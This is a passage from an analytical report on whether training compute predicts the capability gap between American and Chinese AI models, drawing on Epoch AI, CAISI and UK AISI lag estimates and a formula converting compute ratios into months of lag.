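| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most | $119 million | $640 million |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Serving paying customers therefore took 44 per cent of the spending in the first period and 27 per cent in the second. Anthropic says customers wanted more computing than it could supply, so low demand doesn't explain these shares. It chose to keep most of its chips for other work, and it doesn't explain how it divides them. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* suggests a motive, which is that a developer sells access to its models largely to pay for training better ones.

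A developer's internal use of its own models is the hardest category to classify. When Anthropic's staff use Claude to write code or run experiments, the chips perform inference, but the purpose is research. The more of this work AI systems do, the more a developer's research depends on how many copies of its model it can run at once.

### Can China match single models and still fall behind?

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim, who led compute research at the think tank RAND, argued in 2025 that China would probably match American models that year, and that this would matter less than people thought. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can still gather enough to train one. Heim compared chips to production lines. A manufacturer with only a few can still make a flagship product, but it can't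 make many units or try out many new designs.

Heim put total American compute at about ten times China's. If AI systems become something like remote employees, he argued, the United States could employ about ten times as many, in fields from drug discovery to AI research. Export controls would then limit the number of Chinese AI workers more than the quality of the best one. The ratio still looks about right. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that its share is growing. If about 10 per cent is in China, the ratio of compute located in the two countries would be about seven to one.

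The arithmetic supports Heim on a country's best current model. China's entire stock of chips, working together at 35 per cent utilisation, could have finished K3's pre-training in about six hours. But a developer needs more than the chips for a final run to produce a frontier model. Z.ai spent about seven dollars on other research compute for every dollar it spent on final runs. Heim's forecast was also somewhat early, since American government testers still put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. He did concede that the controls might affect single runs more as clusters grow, because matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs.

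Heim's argument is weaker when applied to developing the next model. If AI systems do much of the research, a country that can run many more of them should improve its models faster, making it harder for a rival to keep matching each one. The Hindustan Times reports that some researchers at Chinese companies expect AI that builds its own successors to need infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have. Ten times the chips probably wouldn't mean ten times the progress, because the AI systems doing the research would also need chips for their experiments, and some of their ideas would overlap. Still, a lead in total compute could produce a lead in individual models, though Heim treats the two leads as largely separate.

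The argument is strongest for running AI across an economy, where a shortage of chips directly limits how much work the models can do. But the number of AI workers a country can run also depends on how much compute each one needs. If Chinese models needed half as much compute for the same task, a tenfold American advantage in chips would become a fivefold advantage in workers. Moonshot uses 4-bit numbers to reduce the compute its models need, although Chan notes that such formats make a model somewhat less accurate and that American companies are adopting them too.

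Many American chips also do other work. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta, for instance, uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. OpenAI's chips serve about a billion people around the world. This brings in revenue and influence, but it doesn't show how much American hospitals or factories use AI. The American advantage in chips is therefore better evidence of how widely the country could use AI than of how widely it does.

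### What could replace the final run as an indicator?

Analysts can use at least three broader measures, but those that capture more of what matters for the next model are harder to observe.

| Indicator | What it captures best | What it misses | How well outsiders can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | Ability to make the next model | Serving customers; quality of the research | Only from company accounts or leaks, usually in dollars |
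| Compute per leading developer | Resources that one developer can move between research, training and inference | How the developer divides them | Fairly well for some American developers, poorly for Chinese ones |
| Total national compute | Potential to run AI at scale | Who controls the chips and what they do | Fairly well from chip sales, except for smuggled and rented chips |

Research compute is the closest measure of what goes into producing new models, since it includes failed experiments as well as the final run. But companies define it differently. OpenAI's investors saw separate figures for "training" and "research" without a clear explanation of the difference, Z.ai's total excludes hardware it owns, and Anthropic's seems to include staff use of Claude. DeepSeek publishes no comparable accounts, and Google DeepMind's costs are included in those of a much larger company.

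Spending is also an unreliable measure of computing when prices change. Dwarkesh Podcast reports that the rental price of chips rose more than 40 per cent from its low in February 2026, and that Google pays SpaceX about twice the going rate for a large, secure supply. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending has grown faster than OpenAI's, which has risen 3x a year. Some of the recent growth may reflect higher prices. Comparing countries would need a further correction, because export controls change what Chinese companies pay and which chips they can get.

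Counting each leading developer's chips avoids the problem of prices and can give a very different ranking from the size of final runs. SpaceXAI carried out the largest known training run, for Grok 4, but at the end of 2025 it had the least compute of the five American developers, about a third as much as OpenAI. The size of the run shows that SpaceXAI was willing to concentrate its chips on one model.

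The quality of these counts varies. SpaceXAI keeps most of its chips at two well-known sites, so Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for it is narrow, from 551,000 to 700,000 H100e. Google DeepMind's range is wider, from 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because Google also uses its chips for cloud customers and other products, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it hasn't fully resolved which should count as DeepMind's. OpenAI's total would rise by about a quarter if it included the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models. Capacity can also move quickly between developers. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100e, which shifted a large part of SpaceXAI's capacity to another American developer without changing the national total.

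National compute is therefore the steadier measure for comparing how widely countries could use AI. Compute per leading developer is probably better for comparing who is likely to build the best next model, if the analyst can get figures for both sides. Epoch AI's data on users cover no Chinese developers, and the listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai cover only those two smaller companies. For DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, outsiders can still estimate the compute used in a particular model's final run much more easily than the developer's total compute.

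## How well has the compute gap predicted the capability gap?

If training compute is a good indicator, the country with the larger runs should have the better models, and the size of its compute lead should predict how far behind the other country is. Several organisations have measured how far Chinese models trail American ones, so both predictions can be checked.

### Looking backwards and forwards

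A capability lag can be measured backward or forward. The backward lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The forward lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, so it requires a forecast. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but the forward lag is longer if the leader is improving faster. Epoch AI's two-year gap in training compute was a forward lag, while the backward lag on the same trends was about 16 months.

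The backward and forward lags can differ widely, as Kimi K3 shows. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scaling01 placed it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex from February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro from March, which gives a backward lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Lines fitted to each country's best models gave 6.1 months. For the forward lag, scaling01 estimated when Chinese models would reach an ECI of 161, the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026. On the fitted trend, they would reach it in March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 8.7 to 14.4 months.

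The backward lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. scaling01 measured K3's lag within days of the model's announcement, when the lag was at its shortest.

### The measured lag

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day. It uses only models that had their country's highest ECI when they came out. The lag on a given day is the time since the best American score was last no higher than that day's best Chinese score, with scores within one point treated as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

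In a later update, Epoch AI compared models with released weights, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones, with closed models. Since January 2026, the open models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about that many points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the same gap in points can correspond to very different numbers of months, depending on how fast the leaders were improving.

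CAISI, the US government's testing centre, runs its own tests and uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each task is and how capable each AI model is. Using nine benchmarks in five areas, it found DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about as capable as GPT-5, released in August 2025, Digital Today reports. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and that in cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

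The UK AI Security Institute got a similar result for cybersecurity. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes its finding that on 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack.

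| Evaluation | Chinese model | American models at a similar level | Backward lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | Best on each day, 2023 to 2025 | Various | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Today | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| scaling01, ECI | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

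In late November 2026, Ahmed cited an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Since the start of 2026, broad tests have mostly given lags of four to eight months, with no clear trend within that range.

### Small gaps in score, long gaps in time

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same request. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464.

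The difference of 39 points is 2.7 per cent of the lower rating, but the percentage means nothing, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions would stay the same and the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent. The difference in points does have a meaning. On this kind of scale, the chance that a voter prefers the American model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56 per cent

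Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini by about the same margin. On the ECI, the mini model scores four to six points below GPT-5, and by Epoch AI's method it was about four months behind the American frontier when it came out. A 56 per cent preference is therefore compatible with a lag of several months. Many everyday requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, so voters choose by style. The Next Web contrasts the 2.7 per cent with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those were differences in benchmark scores, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the gap has narrowed.

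K3's results varied even more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the leading American models in Arena's test of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 calculated a backward lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. That index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agents and short coding problems, while the ECI estimates each benchmark's weight from how hard it is and how well it separates models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 had dropped to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index by September, as American companies released newer models.

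K3's cybersecurity scores look much worse than its lag would suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 "significantly below" the leading American models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real software flaws, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

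The assessment does not give a lag in months, but its ExploitBench scores allow a rough estimate. K3 scored 32 per cent, well below Mythos Preview from April 2026. It did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged similar in cybersecurity to an American model from February. K3 was therefore roughly three to five months behind American models, which had improved so fast at this task in early 2026 that a few months made a large difference to the score. The estimate is uncertain because the evaluators ran only a few tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent here but 21 per cent in CAISI's earlier report.

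### Tuned benchmarks and unreleased models

The lag would look shorter than it is if Chinese developers had tuned their models to public tests. Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 points out that the benchmarks included no serious mathematics and nothing on cybersecurity or very long texts. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

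CAISI has a better test for tuning because it keeps one of its benchmarks private. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, while the public SWE-Bench Verified asks it to fix faults in well-known software. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
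| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |

GLM-5.2 is 36 points behind GPT-5.5 on the private test but only 6 behind on the public one. Tuning to the public test could explain this, but GLM-5.2's gap with Opus 4.8 is about the same on both tests, which makes that explanation less certain. These gaps are better compared using odds, the ratio of successes to failures, because scores bunch together near 100 per cent. Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, while GPT-5.5's are 5 times GLM-5.2's on the private test and 1.4 times on the public one. Rewriting a whole program is also a longer task, and Chinese models may be weaker at long tasks. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The Chinese lag in software is therefore probably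 longer than it appears from public tests.

Unreleased models can also hide part of the lag. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was announced. However, an unreleased frontier model doesn't change the backward lag, which depends only on when the leader reached the follower's level. For K3, the hidden part depends on how long OpenAI had been using GPT-5.3-Codex before releasing it and how long Moonshot had been using K3 before its release. ChinaTalk's estimate that American delays add about two months to the lag is plausible, but scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds only about one.

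### From a compute ratio to a number of months

A compute ratio can be converted into a lag under a simple assumption, that developers in both countries have equally good algorithms and data at any given date. Let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and let G be the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. The follower's effective compute today is the leader's divided by R. The leader had that amount L years ago, when its effective compute was smaller than today's by a factor of G^L. So G^L = R, and

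L = ln(R) / ln(G)

G is the growth of training compute multiplied by the growth of algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows 5x a year, G is 5 when algorithms don't improve, 15 when algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, and 30 when it grows 6x a year. The table applies the formula to several of the ratios implied by researchers' estimates.

| Compute ratio | No algorithmic progress (G = 5) | 3x a year (G = 15) | 6x a year (G = 30) |
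|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 (GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max, single runs) | 11 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 8 (trends for the largest runs, January 2025) | 16 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 16 (all compute of the leading developers) | 21 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 25 (Grok 4 and Kimi K3, single runs) | 24 months | 14 months | 11 months |

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag because the follower is assumed to benefit from it too. If Chinese developers got each new method six months late, a ratio of 16 would mean a lag of almost 15 months instead of 12, with algorithms improving 3x a year. In the extreme case, the follower's methods are as old as the American model it matches, so it needs as much compute as that model used, and the lag is 21 months again, however fast algorithms improve.

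### Why the observed lag is shorter

For a compute ratio of 16, the formula predicts a lag of 10 to 12 months between developers with equal algorithms, but the observed average is about seven. At G = 15, a seven-month lag would normally correspond to a compute ratio of about 5, so Chinese developers have performed as if they had about three times their estimated compute. That multiple is between 2 and 6 for values of G between 5 and 30.

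Shared methods probably explain most of the 14-month difference between 21 months and seven. Chinese developers either read about American methods or invent equally good ones, and at 3x a year this accounts for about nine months, leaving about five to explain.

Distillation could explain all of those five months. If it multiplied the follower's effective compute by four, it would shorten the lag by about six months, close to the Institute for Progress's estimate. But the match is weak evidence, because the factor of four is a rough guess and several other explanations would shorten the predicted lag or lengthen the observed one. Using the much higher "catch-up" rates of algorithmic progress in the formula would be circular, because those rates already include the benefits of copying. At 16x a year, the predicted lag is under eight months, which almost eliminates the discrepancy between the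 predicted and observed lags.

Hidden compute could explain less of the difference between the predicted and observed lags. At the top of ChinaTalk's range, Chinese companies would have 1.7 times as many chips as in its central estimate. If the leading developers had the same share of the extra chips as of the others, the compute ratio would fall from 16 to about 9, and the predicted lag from 12 months to about 10. Hidden compute would explain the whole difference only if those developers had about three times the compute that researchers have counted.

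The ratio between single runs may be wrong, or the runs may be unrepresentative. Grok 4 and K3 came out a year apart, and Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its capability. Comparing GPT-5 with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released a month later, gives a ratio of 4.4 and a predicted lag of seven months, which matches the average lag Epoch AI observed. But comparing GPT-5 with Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out two months after Qwen3-Max and scored about the same on the ECI, gives a ratio of 16. Whether the prediction is right therefore depends on which Chinese model an analyst chooses.

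Published estimates also leave out much of the compute spent on post-training. Zilan Qian, writing in ChinaTalk, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training will have fallen from 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7 per cent by late 2026, while post-training will have grown from about 5 per cent to 55 per cent. If American developers have expanded post-training more than Chinese ones have, the true ratio is larger than pre-training estimates suggest, and the short lag is harder to explain.

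Weak benchmarks probably make the lag look a month or two shorter than it is. If the true lag is eight or nine months, distillation and the other explanations have to account for only three or four months of the difference. Shared methods and copying are still the most convincing explanations for most of the difference, but there isn't enough data to determine how much each contributes.

The indicator has done worse at predicting *changes* in the lag. Epoch AI estimates that the ratio of compute between the largest American and Chinese runs was growing by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 a year, which should have lengthened the lag by one or two months a year. Instead, the lag fell from 14 months in spring 2024 to between four and eight months in 2026. Anson Ho, by contrast, thinks the capability gap has stayed fairly steady because the gap in companies' *total* compute has too, but he notes that developers'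 race to master reasoning makes the period hard to interpret.

### Does compute get the order right?

The United States has carried out the largest known training runs and, as the indicator predicts, every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have sometimes led on narrower measures, as K3 did on front-end coding, and DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model on Arena in February 2025.

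Compute seems to predict capability less well when France is included. France's largest known training run, for Mistral Large 2 in 2024, used more than four times as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Yet Qwen3-235B, released in late April 2025, scored 139 on the ECI, while Mistral Medium 3, released about a week later, scored 135. An analyst would have expected a higher score from Mistral based on the size of France's largest run, though the comparison is loose because Mistral hasn't disclosed the compute used for Medium 3.

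Within one country, and at the same date, the largest run has often not produced the best model:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
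| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |

xAI released Grok 3 a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an estimated ten times the compute, and Grok 3 scored lower. Part of the reason may be that Epoch AI tested Claude with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning but lists no reasoning setting for Grok 3. The smaller Grok 3 mini, tested with high reasoning effort, scored 140.7, above the full model.

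Grok 4 is a reasoning model, so the same explanation doesn't apply. Its estimated compute is 7.6 times GPT-5's, so the formula predicts a lead of about nine months at G = 15. Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and scored 2.6 points lower. Both compute estimates are "speculative", but if they are right, the formula's error is larger for these two American companies than for the United States and China.

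Compute still partly predicts how American models rank against each other. Among eight American models from 2025 for which Epoch AI gives both training compute and a capability score, the model with more compute scored higher in 21 of 28 pairs, compared with about 14 expected by chance. (The eight are Grok 3 and 4, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 27B, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick.) Four of the seven exceptions involve a Grok model, and the other three are between small models whose compute differs by less than a factor of two.

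Total compute might rank developers better than single training runs do. OpenAI had the most chips of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025, and its GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score in Epoch AI's table in spring 2026. xAI had the fewest chips, despite its enormous training runs. But Anthropic, with about a third fewer chips than OpenAI, caught up to it in June with the model Claude Fable 5, so the ranking by total compute is also approximate.

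Chinese models hardly allow a test of whether compute predicts capability, because so many of their training runs were of similar size. Epoch AI estimates that several leading Chinese models of 2025 were trained with between 3.0 and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, yet their capability scores range from 136.5 to 145.3. That range is as wide as the gap between the best American and Chinese models at the end of the year. The differences came mostly from further training of similar base models, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. Qwen3-Max was trained with about three times as much compute as any of these models and scored no higher than the best of them. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model, although it was trained with less than a third of Qwen3-Max's compute.

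Training compute seems to predict the ranking of models better in 2026. Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and K3 took about 6 × 10^24, 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and each did better than the one before. However, they were also released in that order, in January, April and July, so an analyst could have ranked them equally well by release date.

### What two countries and a few years can establish

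The evidence covers only the United States and China over about three years, and the United States led throughout. Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day, but the daily values aren't independent, because the lag changes direction only when a new Chinese model comes out. There have been too few of those releases to estimate precisely how the lag depends on compute. The United States also had more investment and an earlier start, and it attracted many of the best researchers, including Chinese ones, so it might have led even with a smaller advantage in compute.

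These data are enough to reject the claims that only compute matters and that it doesn't matter at all. If only compute mattered, the lag would have been closer to two years than seven months. If it didn't matter, developers with so much less of it should have taken the overall lead at least once in three years, though this argument is weaker because the Americans had other advantages too. The data can't be used to tell whether compute predicts a change of leader, because the leader hasn't changed.

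A sudden change in one country's compute would be a better test, and the American rule on rented chips may provide one, though the effect could still be hard to see. If Chinese developers lost all the capacity they rent abroad, they would lose more than a third of the chips that ChinaTalk counts. At G = 15, the formula gives only about two more months of lag for that loss. That is less than the difference between K3's lags on the ECI and on the Artificial Analysis index in the same week.
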